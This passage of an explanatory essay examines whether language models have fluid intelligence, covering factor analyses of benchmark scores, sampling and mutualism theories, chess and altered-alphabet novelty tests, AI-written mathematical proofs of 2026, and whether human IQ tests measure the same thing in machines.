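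The studies that find one factor mostly use a stricter rule called parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than random scores would produce. When the general factor is very strong, this rule can hardly detect a second one. In Krakauer's analysis of five benchmarks, the first component had a variance of 4.50, on a scale where a single test has a variance of about 1. The other four components had a combined variance of 0.53, but the second needed a variance of 1.48 to be kept. A modest fluid factor could therefore exist in these scores without this rule detecting it.

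Predicting scores is a more sensitive way to check for additional factors. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed complete scores from a July 2026 leaderboard, covering 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting). Parallel analysis again kept one factor. Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, concentrating on four benchmarks that imitate paid work. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was small and disappeared with some prediction methods, but it suggests that the scores contain more than one dimension. It does not show that any extra dimension is fluid reasoning. The other eight benchmarks covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, finding information in long documents and following instructions, so the set was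 poorly suited to finding a fluid factor.

### How much size and release date explain

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026, Kearns (2025) tested whether model size was a common cause of scores on different tasks. The thesis used scores from 4,395 models on 19 tasks, which included detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and tracking objects as people swap them. In a conventional factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and larger models scored higher on it. Kearns then subtracted from each score the amount predicted by the model's number of parameters, and the average correlation between task scores fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

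Size therefore explains part of the pattern, but the remaining correlation is about as strong as the one in people. Training data may explain some of what remains, since models of the same size can learn from very different amounts of text.

Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is mainly a proxy for size. In Kearns's preferred statistical model, three factors explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance in scores. The smallest, a possible fluid factor, involves tasks with many steps, such as tracking the swapped objects. Unlike the conventional model, this one includes size and rescales the scores so that differences near chance or near 100% count for more. A version with the rescaling but without size gave almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling broke up the general factor. The factor for many-step tasks also appears mostly in the largest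 AI models, so it may separate hard tasks from easy ones rather than reasoning from knowledge.

Leading developers now rarely publish the sizes of their models, so Krakauer and Zhu used release dates instead. Krakauer's April 2026 paper covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, although more than half of the scores are missing. Nineteen models had complete scores on the five benchmarks with the best data, and for these the first component explained 90% of the variance. After Krakauer removed the general improvement over time, it explained 77%. In Zhu's newer data, the same kind of adjustment reduced the shared variance explained by the main factor from 75% to 60%, but with so few models the true reduction could be from nothing to about 33 percentage points.

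A sample that mixes models from 2023 and 2025 resembles a sample of children aged 4 to 16. Older children do better on nearly every test, so test scores correlate more strongly across the whole sample than among children of one age. Adjusting for release date corrects for this, but it also removes any real gains in reasoning that newer models have made.

### What happened when reasoning models arrived

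In September 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. If these models improved at reasoning without gaining as much knowledge, a single general factor should fit the scores less well. Krakauer looked for this change by dividing the models into four periods and analysing their scores on four benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding.

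| Period | Models | Variance explained by first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

In the last period a second component explained about 35% of the variance. Krakauer describes it as separating "depth of search" from "breadth of recall", which is very close to the distinction between Gf and crystallised intelligence (Gc). However, it is based on four models, which can differ along at most three independent dimensions, so the first two components must explain at least two thirds of the variance whatever the models can do. Krakauer says the data cannot confirm a second factor.

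The fall to 64% has other possible explanations. By then the best models were close to the maximum score on several of these benchmarks, and when scores bunch together at the top, the small differences between them are largely chance. A figure of 64% would also not be low for people, since four tests that correlated at 0.5 would give 63%. Krakauer has somewhat better evidence for an earlier decline. On five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in the period up to March 2024 to 77% in the following six months, with seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes this decline to companies building more specialised models. Most of the decline must have happened before reasoning models were available.

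Krakauer also removed the first component and examined what was left. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. Krakauer interprets them as trade-offs in which a model that is better at one thing is worse at another, but arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same average. The first component is almost a plain average of the five scores, so what is left of each model's scores after removing it must add up to roughly zero. Five remainders under that constraint correlate at about −0.25 on average. Competition mathematics and graduate science remained positively correlated, which the arithmetic does not require and which could reflect shared reasoning. But that correlation dropped from 0.92 in one period to 0.13 in the next, so it is too unstable to count as a factor.

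### Explanations that do not need a general ability

Psychologists have argued for a century about whether the positive manifold requires a general ability. According to three theories, it does not, and each theory makes predictions researchers could test on machines.

The oldest is the sampling theory of Godfrey Thomson, who started from experiments with dice, as *A gaggle of g's* recounts. In its simplest form, the mind contains a very large number of small, independent processes, and each test draws on a random portion of them. Two tests correlate because their portions overlap. If one test uses a fraction p of the processes and another uses a fraction q, then

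correlation = √p × √q

Two tests that each use 80% of the processes correlate at 0.8. The equation has the same form as the one for a general factor, with √p and √q as the loadings, so the correlations cannot show which theory is right. *Measuring mental capacity* likewise finds that a modern version of Thomson's theory is statistically indistinguishable from a general factor, although the two imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

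In machines, however, researchers can examine which parts of the network a model uses for each test. Sampling theory predicts that scores on two benchmarks will correlate to the extent that models use the same parts for both, and that disabling those parts will lower both scores. Merullo and colleagues have disabled components that models needed for reciting facts but not for much of their logical reasoning. If models used many of the same parts across reasoning tests but few of those parts for recall tests, sampling theory would predict that reasoning scores would correlate more strongly with one another than with recall scores, even though no single part was a general reasoning ability.

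Mutualism explains the correlations through growth. According to *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006), abilities can start out unrelated and come to correlate because they help one another develop. Suppose that reasoning and vocabulary would reach levels A and B on their own, that A and B are unrelated and vary equally across people, and that each ability gains half the level of the other:

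reasoning = A + 0.5 × vocabulary
vocabulary = B + 0.5 × reasoning

Solving the two equations gives reasoning = (4A + 2B)/3 and vocabulary = (2A + 4B)/3. Both now depend on A and B, and they correlate at 0.8 without any common cause.

Mutualism predicts that the general factor will grow stronger as abilities develop. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this on 5,200 people aged from two and a half to 90. The factor grew slightly stronger until about age 10, but much or all of the increase came from differences in the number of tests at each age, so the study did not confirm the prediction. Machines would allow a better experiment because developers can save copies of a model throughout training. Researchers could check whether the scores of many models become more closely correlated as training proceeds. They could also train a model on one skill and check whether others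 improve, as mutualism requires. Such transfer would not be necessary if a single cause improved every skill separately.

Process overlap theory is a modern form of sampling theory. It holds that all tests draw on a common pool of general processes, such as those that control attention, while only similar tests also share specialised ones. Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) explain that this is why similar tests cluster together. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) emphasises that the general factor is then a result of the overlap rather than an ability. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ is an index of several specific abilities, which makes it formative, like an index of social class.

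The theory applies to a machine only if the machine has something comparable to those general processes. One candidate is keeping track of intermediate results. If many benchmarks depend on it, scores on the benchmarks that require it most should correlate most strongly, and letting a model write down its intermediate results should weaken the correlations.

None of these theories has passed such a test on language models. Each of them can explain a strong general factor, so finding that factor does not establish that models have a general ability, let alone a fluid one.

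### Objections to treating models as a population

The usual methods assume that each test-taker is a separate case, but many public models are modified copies of the same few originals. Testing a thousand variants of one model is closer to testing one person a thousand times. Ilić and Gignac reply that they removed 85% of their original 3,862 models and that less strict filtering gave very similar results. But their final filter compared only names and sizes, so it would have kept a renamed copy. Zhu has stronger evidence, because the main factor's share of the common variance rose from 75% to 90% when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model. Duplicates therefore do not seem to create the general factor, although they do make samples look larger than they are.

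Krakauer also objects that language models train on overlapping collections of internet text, so shared data may explain their correlated scores. Data that every model has seen equally cannot explain the correlations, because only differences between models produce them. But some models train on more of the same text, or on a better selection, and could score higher on many benchmarks as a result. People also differ in how much schooling they receive in a broadly similar curriculum. Psychologists can compare people with the same schooling, but developers rarely disclose enough about their data for anyone to compare models in this way.

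Developers also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. If some companies do this more than others, their models will do well on all the popular tests, and a general factor will appear that partly measures how much each company prepared for them. Adjusting for size or date would not remove this effect. Ilić and Gignac note that researchers know they should not train models on the tests themselves, but a company can train on similar questions without breaking that rule. The only convincing way to rule out this explanation is to use tests that developers had no chance to prepare for.

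Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that do well in internal testing, and that the population of models changes quickly. Selective release would usually weaken correlations by narrowing the range of scores, so it is a poor explanation for such strong ones. Rapid change is a more serious problem for a fluid factor. *BenchScope* (2026) found that only the first two components of a coding benchmark recurred across different subsets of models. The smaller components depended on which models were in the sample.

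### What would show a fluid factor

A convincing study would need better tests. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), fluid intelligence (Gf) includes deductive, quantitative and inductive reasoning, and a good test should cover all three. The tests would therefore need to include several unfamiliar problems of each kind, in more than one format, and several tests of knowledge. The study would also need many separately trained models from the same period, with known size and training compute.

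A fluid factor would have to meet three conditions. First, the reasoning tests would have to correlate with one another more strongly than the general factor predicts, even when they differ in format and content, and the knowledge tests would have to fall outside this group. Second, the same group would have to appear in a new set of models. Third, the factor would have to help predict scores on a reasoning test that was not used to find it, which is the kind of check Zhu proposes for new benchmarks.

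Some psychologists believe that Gf is identical to g. If so, no separate fluid factor would appear, and the general factor would have to be most closely tied to tests of unfamiliar reasoning problems, which it has not been so far. In Ilić and Gignac's study, the test most closely tied to the general factor combined algebra, statistics and econometrics, all of which students have to learn. In Krakauer's analysis of five benchmarks, every benchmark contributed almost equally to the general factor.

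Even a factor that met these conditions would only summarise differences between models. To show that it had a cause inside them, researchers would have to change that cause and measure the effect on scores. They can do this with many current models, because users can set how much the model reasons before it answers without changing its stored knowledge. If more reasoning raised scores on every kind of unfamiliar problem but not on factual recall, that would be good evidence for a common process behind the reasoning scores. If it helped only with mathematics and coding, which developers often use to train reasoning models, a narrower skill would be the more likely explanation.

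## Whether a trained machine can meet a new problem

Most people who deny that machines have fluid intelligence (Gf) mean that a model cannot solve a problem unless it has already learned how. Some of them think this follows from how developers build language models, and that no test could therefore show otherwise.

### The argument that everything in a model is crystallised

The argument is that a language model has no fluid intelligence, because it learns everything it can do from data, and whatever a system has learned is crystallised intelligence.

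The first premise is nearly true of a model's abilities, since a network with random parameters cannot solve anything. It is less true of a model's answers, which also depend on the input, and the input may contain something that was not in the training text. If a researcher shuffles the alphabet and asks which letter now follows *m*, the model uses an ability it learned in training to find the next item in a list, but the answer depends on the new order.

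The argument is persuasive only if "crystallised" changes meaning between the second premise and the conclusion. If the word means "acquired through learning", the premise is true by definition, but the conclusion is only that models learned their abilities, which nobody disputes. If it means "useful only for problems like those already learned", the conclusion would matter a great deal, but the premise is false. Language models, for example, acquire induction heads in training, and these work even on random sequences.

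If learning were enough to make an ability crystallised, much of human Gf would be crystallised too. James Flynn reported in *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987) that young Dutch men gained about 20 IQ points on a matrix test between 1952 and 1982. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries. Scores on fluid tests, which are supposed to depend least on learning, rose by about 0.41 points a year, about twice as fast as the 0.21 points on crystallised tests. Genes cannot have changed enough in that time to explain these gains, so the cause must be how people lived, although better nutrition and health, rather than learning, may account for part of them.

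Studies of schooling and practice give more direct evidence of learning. Judd and colleagues found that schooling improved children's fluid reasoning. *Retesting in Selection*, a 2007 review of 50 studies by Hausknecht and colleagues, found that people who retook a cognitive test gained about a quarter of a standard deviation on average.

People may have become better at the tests without becoming better at reasoning. Wicherts and colleagues found some support for this in 2004, when they reported that gains between generations did not look like a simple rise in the underlying abilities. But if learning can raise matrix scores without raising Gf, matrix scores are an imperfect guide to Gf in people as well as in machines. If learning raises Gf itself, an ability can be both learned and fluid. Either way, how a model acquired its abilities does not settle whether they are fluid. Only tests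 can show whether what models learn extends to new problems.

### What counts as new

A problem can be new to a model because it did not appear with its answer in the training data. The rule needed to solve it may also be new. Psychologists who design tests of fluid intelligence also want problems that need little knowledge, so that people with different schooling start on roughly equal terms. A problem can have any of these properties without the others.

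| Problem for a language model | New item? | New rule? | Needs little knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published matrix puzzle | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Multiplying two random 12-digit numbers | Almost certainly | No | Yes |
| A letter puzzle in a freshly shuffled alphabet | Yes | Mostly not | Yes |
| A chess position with pieces placed at random | Yes | No | Only the rules of chess |
| An open problem in mathematics | Its solution is new | Sometimes | No |

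New test items are easy to make, because a program can generate more of them than anyone could have written down. It is much harder to guarantee that the rule behind an item is new, because outsiders can seldom search a model's training data, and because whether a rule counts as new depends on how generally it is described. For example, "replace the last letter with the next one in this shuffled alphabet" is new if the rule includes the shuffled order, but it is also a case of "take the next item in a list", which is a very old rule.

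Claims about Gf often use evidence of one kind of novelty to draw a conclusion about another. An enthusiast may show that a model solves new items and conclude that it can discover new rules. A sceptic may show that it fails on puzzles that need little knowledge and conclude that it cannot solve anything new. *ARCANA* (2026) presents a benchmark of far analogy, which means applying a relation from one subject to a very different one. It offers the benchmark as a way to fill a gap in the testing of fluid intelligence, and reports that people do substantially better than models. But Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, argues that analogy requires knowledge of the subjects involved. People are also often bad at it. In an experiment by Gick and Holyoak, participants had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with radiation without damaging the tissue around it. They had just read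 a military story with the same kind of solution, but few used it unless told it might be relevant. A far analogy can therefore be new and still be a poor test of Gf in the psychologists' sense.

### Chess positions nobody has played

Chess is useful for studying new problems because the rules are the same in every position and records of human games show which positions are common. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, prepared three sets of 500 positions. The first set contained familiar positions, each of which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the second, a program made ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position and discarded any result that was in the database. For the third, it placed both kings and up to ten other pieces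 per side on random squares, producing positions that would almost never arise in a real game.

The models received each position as a line of text and had to name the best move. At their lowest reasoning settings, they proposed illegal moves far more often in unfamiliar positions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so in 0.2% of familiar positions, 8.2% of those reached by random moves and 51.6% of those with randomly placed pieces. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%.

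Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence that the models fail to generalise, since a player who has learned the rules should be able to apply them anywhere. Gemini's results are more convincing than Claude's, because about 14% of Claude's answers were not valid chess notation. The study counted these as illegal moves, and they make up nearly half of Claude's total. The pattern still persisted when the researchers used a second notation that the models had also supplied. Another difficulty is that the rules are harder to apply in some positions than in others. A king on a random square is probably in check more often, and when it is, most otherwise legal moves are illegal.

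The study did not test people on the same positions. People also rely on familiar patterns in chess. Chase and Simon found in 1973 that masters remembered positions from real games far better than beginners did, but lost most of this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Even so, a master would be very unlikely to move a bishop like a knight in a random position.

The quality of the moves is harder to interpret. Pleiss and colleagues used a strong chess program to measure how much each move lost in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value, and counted each illegal move as a loss of 1,000. When OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoned at moderate length instead of minimally, its average loss fell by 77%, to 12, in familiar positions, but by only 65%, to 299, in positions with randomly placed pieces. From this, they suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorised.

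The same figures can support a different conclusion, because in absolute terms reasoning saved about 40 centipawns per move in familiar positions and about 550 in random ones, where memory should have helped least. The random positions may also offer more ways to lose material. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that learned by playing against itself, never made an illegal move, but its average loss also varied across the three sets, from 4 to 54 centipawns. The study shows that language models answering with little reasoning have an unreliable grasp of the rules in strange positions. It is much weaker evidence that reasoning cannot make up for this, and it included no model released after February 2026.

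A network can also learn the rules of a game in a form that carries over to games unlike those it was trained on. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They withheld from training every game that began with one of the possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games, and the model still predicted legal moves in those games. This was a milder test than placing chess pieces at random, because the withheld games still developed in the normal way. The researchers could also read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they changed the internal record of a disc, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

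### Analogies in altered alphabets

Another dispute concerns letter puzzles, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced to study analogy in a simple setting. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues gave puzzles like this to OpenAI's GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of puzzle, and the researchers concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in it.

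Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on similar material in its training data. Damian Hodel and Jevin West tried the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet and found that GPT-3 did worse. In a larger comparison, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) tested people and models on alphabets with between 2 and 20 letters moved, or with symbols in place of letters, and showed the new order with each puzzle. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell, most sharply with symbols. On puzzles with an added complication, such as reversing the target string, people scored 36% and GPT-4 27%.

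Before that comparison appeared, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, had answered Hodel and West and an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in the list, and language models were known to count badly. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it used code to find the positions without being told to, and solved the puzzles about as well as people did. Its mistakes also resembled human ones, since 46% followed a simpler but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's paper.

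This shows that GPT-4 could solve such puzzles with help, but it doesn't show that counting was the only obstacle. The version without code had to answer immediately, while the version with code usually also wrote out its reasoning, so the improvement may have come from the code or from the reasoning. Counting also explains little about another result in Lewis and Mitchell's later paper, which used matrix puzzles made of digits. The missing entry in these puzzles is normally at the bottom right. When they moved the gap elsewhere, people's accuracy went from 72% to 77%, but GPT-4's dropped from 81% to 48%, even though it could locate the gap in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy. It seems to have learned a way of completing matrices that depended on their usual layout.

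Children are a useful comparison because they have had little practice with analogy puzzles. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave the same simple puzzles to 62 adults, 42 children aged 7 to 9 and four newer models. The puzzles used the Latin alphabet, then the Greek alphabet, then an invented list of symbols.

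| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o did much better than the children with the familiar alphabet but much worse with symbols. Claude 3.5 could name the next and previous symbols about as well as the next and previous letters, so the difficulty was not always in reading the list. But the researchers limited each answer to ten tokens, which are words or parts of words, so the models had no room to write out their reasoning.

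The other results are mixed. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fell from 35% with the normal alphabet to zero with the most heavily shuffled ones, though each alphabet had only 20 puzzles. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes a task in which models had to turn relations between words into strings of symbols. Claude 3 matched people on it, but two other models did not.

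By July 2026 the altered alphabet had become a standard test. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) gave 500 of these puzzles to 82 models as a "pure" measure of Gf, to see how closely it was related to creativity. The puzzles need little knowledge, but their rules are familiar, such as taking the next item or removing a repeated one. The puzzles are also less novel than they were, because Lewis and Mitchell put their materials online and later models may have trained on similar puzzles. Accuracy on the puzzles correlated with creativity at 0.55, while scores on a general knowledge test correlated with it at 0.62. This small difference gives no reason to think that the two tests measure different abilities.

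The models of 2022 to 2024 had learned rules that were partly tied to the material they learned them from. When they had to answer at once, they applied the rule "take the next item" less reliably to an unfamiliar list than to a familiar one. Few adults or children showed this drop in reliability. GPT-4 matched people when it could reason at length and run code. Models now commonly do both, so we can infer little from these results about what current systems can do.

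### Grid puzzles made by a program

The benchmark in *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* produces new items automatically. Each of its 36 tasks shows pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to infer the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to another grid. One program generates the starting grids and another works out the correct answers, so researchers can vary a single feature, such as how far an object moves, while keeping the rule the same. The tasks have four levels. These are the average scores of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two early reasoning models, and of GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model:

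| Level | Typical rules | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Size, number, shape | 62% | 58% | 51% |
| Spatial | Moving, rotating, reflecting | 59% | 63% | 10% |
| Sequential | Categorising, sorting, planning | 29% | 36% | 8% |
| Conceptual | Gravity, reflection of light, expansion | 3% | 1% | 0% |

The paper concludes that language models are far from human-like fluid intelligence. Its main results include no human scores, so they do not show how large the gap is. The models performed worst on puzzles that require concepts from physics, but these results are the weakest evidence for the conclusion because a psychologist would try to keep such knowledge out of a test of fluid intelligence.

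The drop on the planning tasks also has more than one possible explanation. Most models could solve puzzles that needed one step of planning but failed those that needed two. They may never have found the rule, or they may have found it and lost track while applying it. Marking only the final grid doesn't show which happened.

Results for the same rule in different directions are more informative. Claude 3.7 moved objects down correctly in 95% of cases but to the right in only 44%. Someone who understands "move the object three squares" can do it in any direction. The models received each grid as rows of numbers, so moving an object down meant putting its numbers in a different row, while moving it sideways meant shifting them within a row. Claude 3.7 may have learned a separate procedure for each instead of one general rule. That would limit its ability to generalise, but the model dates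 from early 2025, and newer models have done far better on the similar grid puzzles of ARC-AGI.

### Open problems that AI solved in 2026

The answer to an open mathematical problem can't have been in the training data, because nobody knew it. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

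The problem concerns two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, they are

determinant = ad − bc
permanent = ad + bc

For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of very many products, and they differ only in that some signs are negative in the determinant. Those negative signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly. The AI systems proved that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications it requires, however they are arranged, grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both companies supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

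The day after Anthropic's proof appeared, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent describes how the work of multiplying two n-by-n tables grows with n. The school method takes about n³ operations, and decades of research had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, lowering the exponent from 3 to 9/4 reduces the number of operations from a trillion to a billion. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and the November proof established that no method can have a lower exponent.

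Recalling an answer cannot explain these results. The exponent shows this especially clearly, because many researchers expected it to be 2, so a model that repeated the prevailing opinion would have been wrong. Close human guidance is not a good general explanation either. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The company posted solutions or progress on 372 of them.

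The results do not show how new the methods were, and some of the AI mathematics of 2026 clearly applied known methods. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes AI-assisted searches that broke a record for elliptic curves, a type of equation, with a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. A committee of outside experts accepted OpenAI's AI-written proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, but said that it did not properly credit the earlier human work on which it rested. Human mathematicians build on earlier work too, so this does not make the results less impressive, and a proof can be new as a whole even if every technique in it is old.

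The results also do not establish whether models have Gf in the psychologists' sense, because research mathematics requires a great deal of knowledge. A very able person who had never studied the subject could not understand the statement that VP ≠ VNP. A model that knows far more mathematics than any person might succeed with only a modest ability to find new ideas, provided it can try a great many combinations of known ones. Or that ability might be remarkable. The proofs alone are not enough to determine which is true, but they do refute the claim that language models can solve only problems whose answers they have already learned.

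### Finding a principle while in use

A more careful sceptic could accept all of this and still hold that models are much better at using principles than at finding them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* similarly argues that a model may have a crystallised understanding of many principles and still be weak at fluid understanding. Critics have described what language models learn as heuristics, templates or pieces of procedure. On this view, that description may be accurate, but a learned procedure can still be a form of understanding, as when a network finds a general method for addition.

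The distinction is useful because it separates whether a model has learned anything general from whether it can discover something general without further training. The argument that machine intelligence is all crystallised conflates the two. The evidence that models are weak at discovery is less secure. The paper relies mainly on the difficulty models had with ARC-AGI puzzles, and their scores on those puzzles have since risen steeply.

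A failure on an unfamiliar problem also does not prove that the model lacks the principle. According to the same paper, a language model contains many mechanisms of very different quality that work in parallel, and a crude one can override a better one. For example, researchers found a circuit that correctly follows the form of a logical argument, but models were still less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were absurd. Something similar could explain the chess results. A model might have learned how each piece moves, but in a strange position its habits from ordinary games might outweigh that knowledge.

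Conversely, success can overstate a model's ability, because a model that appears to discover a rule from examples may only be selecting one it already has. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studied what happens inside two small models when they see examples of a rule, including "replace the last letter with the next one" and "replace the first letter with the previous one". The examples strengthened a circuit that training had already formed. After two examples, the models had largely mastered the first rule but still struggled with the second.

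Selecting and discovering are not completely separate, since people also build new ideas from old ones. If a model combines familiar operations in a way that no training text did, and the combination works on further cases, it has found a new rule in the same sense that a person would have. The mathematical results make it likely that some models can do this, at least in mathematics. To confirm it, researchers would need to search an entire training set, remove every example that used a particular rule, train a model on the rest, and check whether it could work out the rule from a few examples in its input. Li and colleagues came close with Othello-GPT, but they withheld games rather than a rule, and the remaining games still followed every rule the model needed.

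## Whether a human intelligence test measures the same thing in a machine

Even when the problems on a test are new to a model, its score may not mean what the same score means for a person. Psychologists validated their tests on people, who have similar senses and memory limits. A model might score well without the ability that produces high scores in people, or score badly because it misread a picture.

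### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a version of this problem whenever they compare groups of people. A word problem about train times measures arithmetic in native English speakers, but in people who have just begun learning English it also measures how much English they know. Of two people equally good at arithmetic, the one who reads English less well will tend to score lower.

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if people with the same level of the attribute have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to. William Meredith gave the standard definition in 1993. In simplified form it is

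P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

Researchers usually check this by fitting a factor model to each group and comparing the results. For a single item, the model is

item score = α + λ × ability + e

where α is the expected score at average ability, λ is the loading, and e is whatever is specific to the item. A weaker form, metric invariance, requires only that the loadings match. Comparing the two groups' scores requires α to match as well.

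Suppose people's scores on a reasoning test follow 50 + 10 × ability and models' scores follow 70 + 2 × ability, with ability measured in standard deviations from the human average. A person who scores 70 is then two standard deviations above average, but a model with the same score reasons only as well as the average person. Even a large improvement in the model's reasoning would barely change its score. Someone who saw only the scores would notice neither problem.

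*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure of this kind on a personality questionnaire. One item asks about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, and is meant to measure open-mindedness. Among 470 people, the item's loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in answers. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained about 6%.

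The result is hard to interpret because it comes from treating 100 runs of one model as a population. Those runs differ only because the model chooses its words partly at random. Schmiedek and colleagues found that one person's scores over about 100 days do not have the same structure as scores across people, so a human tested this way might fail the check too. A fairer check would compare many people with many separately trained models.

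### Digit span

In the digit span test, an examiner reads out a series of digits, such as 7, 2, 9, 4, and the test-taker repeats it. The series get longer until the test-taker fails. In harder versions, the test-taker repeats the digits in reverse or in numerical order. People have to hold the digits in working memory, which is closely related to fluid intelligence (Gf), so a long span is some evidence of good reasoning.

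A language model receives the digits as text and can refer back to them while it writes its answer. Its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, holds thousands of words, so nine digits fit easily. Repeating them only requires copying, and an induction head, a circuit that continues repeated patterns, might be enough for that.

Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave ten models parts of an older edition of the Wechsler scale. Nine reached the 99.9th percentile for digit span overall. When repeating digits in their original order, all ten scored at the 99.6th percentile, including Gemini Nano, a small Google model that was at the 2nd percentile for vocabulary and the 0.1st for explaining how two words are alike. When weak and strong models all get the same score, that score can't be used to infer their other abilities.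 Repeating the digits in reverse was more informative, since Gemini Nano dropped to the 2nd percentile while the others stayed at the 98th or above.

Six of the models could also process images, and five of these scored at the 0.1th percentile on matrix reasoning. It would be extraordinary for a person with such a good memory to reason so poorly. But all six models also scored at the 0.1th percentile on a test of saying what was missing from a picture, which takes much less reasoning. The five probably failed the matrices at least partly because they could not make out the figures. Their memory and matrix scores are therefore weak evidence of how memory and reasoning are related in a model.

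### IQ scores and neuropsychological tests

In *Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models*, Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Irvine, gave 18 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, a whole IQ test with 14 sections of verbal, numerical and visual puzzles. The best models had an estimated IQ of about 125 on text questions and 103 on visual ones, according to *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026). GPT-4 answered 79% of the verbal questions correctly and 53% of the numerical ones. No model scored above 20% on finding missing numbers, and every model scored zero on counting shapes hidden in a larger figure.

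Petrova describes the test as a measure of fluid intelligence, but its verbal sections included synonyms, a standard measure of crystallised intelligence (Gc). An overall IQ is also less informative for a model than for a person, because a model can do very well on some sections and get nothing right on another. Abdelkarim and colleagues defend IQ tests as a standard way to compare models over time and with people. Comparing models over time does not require the test to measure the same thing in models as in people, but this test dates from 1996, and newer models may have seen its questions in training.

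*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its battery included matrices, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Eleven people took the box and card tests, and nine took the matrices in text form.

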